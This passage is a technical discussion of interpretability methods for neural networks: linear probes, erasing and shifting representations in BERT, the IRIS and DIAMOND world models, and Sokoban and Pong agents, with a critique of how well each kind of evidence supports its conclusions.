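In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, yet removing this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy at all. When the word was hidden and BERT had to guess it from context, removing the information lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt BERT's performance (a rank correlation of 0.085), though six is a very small sample.

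Erasing the finer parts of speech caused a drop of 82 percentage points, but removing the same number of random directions caused a drop of 38 (last column of the table). Much of the first drop could therefore come from deleting 585 of the 768 dimensions, whatever they contained.

A second control checks whether the erased directions also carried other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels can explain why it fell. With fine-grained part-of-speech labels, accuracy returned to 92.7%.

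Erasing the ball's height from a Pong agent's representation and then restoring it can wrongly suggest that the agent uses the ball's height, because the enemy paddle's height is nearly the same. If the representation contains the enemy's height and nothing about the ball, a probe for the ball's height will find the direction that encodes the enemy's. Erasing that direction will ruin the agent's play, and adding back the ball's true height will repair it, even though the agent never used the ball's height. To avoid this error, the researcher has to fit the probes on frames where the two heights are unrelated, so that the erased direction encodes only one of them.

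### Shifting a position instead

A researcher can also keep the position but change its value. If ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

h' = h + αŵ

and the probe's prediction changes by α‖w‖. To make the representation "say" that the ball is 20 pixels higher, the researcher sets α to 20/‖w‖. If the policy uses this position, the agent should then act as if the ball were 20 pixels higher.

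Correlated objects can give a false result here too. Suppose one feature holds the ball's height, another holds the enemy's, and the policy moves the agent up if the enemy's feature is above 0.5. A ridge probe for the ball, fitted on ordinary frames, would put a weight of about ½ on each feature. Raising the probe's reading from 0.4 to 0.6 then raises both features by 0.2. The enemy's feature crosses 0.5 and the agent moves up, so the policy appears to use the ball's position even though it responds only to the enemy's.

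#### The test on IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* applied such shifts to an Atari network. It first probed IRIS and DIAMOND on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, using ridge regression. IRIS compresses a frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 16 codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. DIAMOND starts from noise and gradually turns it into the next frame. These are the best scores from any layer in Breakout, with three baselines:

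| R² in Breakout | Ball's x | Ball's y | Paddle's x |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |

The paddle's position could be read almost perfectly from the raw pixels, so the high paddle scores show only that the models preserved it. The ball results are more interesting because both models clearly beat the baselines. The probes located the ball even better in Pong.

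The baselines are probably too weak, though. Scores so far below 0 mean that the probes overfitted. All the probes had the same fixed penalty on their weights, and a stronger penalty would presumably have raised the baselines to about 0 or higher. The size of the models' lead is therefore uncertain.

The paper then shifted the activations in one of IRIS's middle layers along the probe directions and measured the change in the predicted codes by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In Breakout, the correlation between the size of the shift, |α|, and the divergence was at least 0.96 for every variable. The paper takes this as confirmation that IRIS uses the positions it represents.

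That conclusion doesn't follow, because almost any direction would produce such a correlation. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift:

KL ≈ cα²

The constant c depends on how sensitive the output is to that direction. If the shifts are evenly spaced from 0 to some maximum, the correlation between |α| and α² is √(15/16), or about 0.97. The paper reports 0.97 for the ball's x, the ball's y and the paddle. Because c cancels out of the correlation, a direction with a thousandth of the effect would also give 0.97, and only a direction with no effect would fail the test.

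The effect sizes are more informative than the correlations. At a shift of 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, and the paper suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle. But the same α can correspond to different distances on the screen, because ‖w‖ differs between probes. It isn't clear how many pixels either object should have moved.

The paper doesn't report two checks that would make this a real test. The first is to shift the activations by the same amount in random directions and see whether the probe's direction has a larger effect. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), which steers language-model agents, includes random and shuffled directions of matched length for this reason. The second is to draw the predicted frame and find the ball in it. An edit meant to move the ball 20 pixels to the right should move it about that far, and reversing the edit should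 move it left. KL divergence can't show this because it doesn't indicate which way the ball moved.

Even a successful check would concern how IRIS predicts the next frame, not how a policy chooses a move.

### Has anyone steered a reward-trained agent with probes?

The best example comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* probed a reward-trained agent for its plans instead of current positions. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction.

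The researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for a box's path.

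As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the success rates, with standard deviations over five probes.

| Edit | Layer | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
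| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

This is much stronger evidence than the IRIS correlations, because the researchers specified the behaviour in advance and the agent produced it. The control was necessary, since random vectors also sent the agent down the long route about 30% of the time, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can deter it. The large standard deviations show that some random vectors worked far better than others, so five is a small sample for comparison.

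A second study makes the result for the agent's path look less general. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose. They changed the activations only as far as necessary:

h' = h + max(0, α − p · h) p / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for one direction, such as "up", and α is the score the edit should produce. If the score p · h is 4 and α is 10, the edit raises it by 6. If the score is already above 10, the edit changes nothing.

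The probe for box movements had an F1 of 86.4%, and editing its reading changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. The probe for the agent's own movements had an F1 of 72.3%, but editing its reading worked in only 7.1% of cases. A third probe, for which box the agent would push next, had a slightly higher F1 than the second (74.2%), but its edits worked even less often (5.5%).

The edit, rather than the agent, may have caused some of the failures. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the activations for the square that the agent or box was on, so the activations for other squares still contained the old plan. The agent also seemed to avoid pushes that would leave a box stuck. The success rate for boxes rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, though three attempts would raise the rate for any method. Edits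 to an Atari agent's convolutional layers could also be incomplete, since a ball's position may affect activations in several neighbouring places, and editing only one would leave contradictory information in the others.

Researchers have steered other policies without probes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) added a "top-right vector" to a policy's activations, and the agent often went to the top-right corner when it would otherwise have stopped short. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) compared several ways of making a gridworld agent prefer one of two routes. It used random directions as a baseline and chose the strength of each edit on separate validation data. This prevents researchers from trying many strengths and reporting the one that happened to work.

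No published study seems to have shifted an Atari policy's activations along a probe's direction for an object's position and measured the effect on its actions, although one may exist that is described in different terms. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* made a related edit, but to the weights of agents in small grid games.

#### How would this work in Pong?

At the last layer of a DQN or PPO agent, a shift is easy to analyse because the action layer is linear. If a_k is the list of weights for action k, shifting by α changes that action's score by

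α (a_k · ŵ)

This change is the same in every frame, and only how it differs between actions can affect the choice. A researcher can therefore compare the probe's direction with a_up − a_down, the difference between the weights for up and down. With 256 features, the cosine between this difference and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06, so a cosine of 0.3 would be very unlikely by chance.

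Random directions may be too easy a comparison for the ball's probe. Norton found that the activity in two good Pong agents was concentrated in about 12 directions, and most random directions hardly overlap with those. Fairer comparisons would be probes for other objects, or differences in activation between pairs of real frames.

Combining the two kinds of intervention would give a stricter test. The researcher moves the ball 20 pixels in the game and records how the action scores change. Then the researcher shows the agent the edited screen again, but resets the activations along the probe's direction to their value on the original screen. If the action scores return to about their original values, the policy receives the ball's position through that direction. If the reset hardly changes the scores, the position reaches the policy by some other route, and the probe has found a copy that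 the agent doesn't use.
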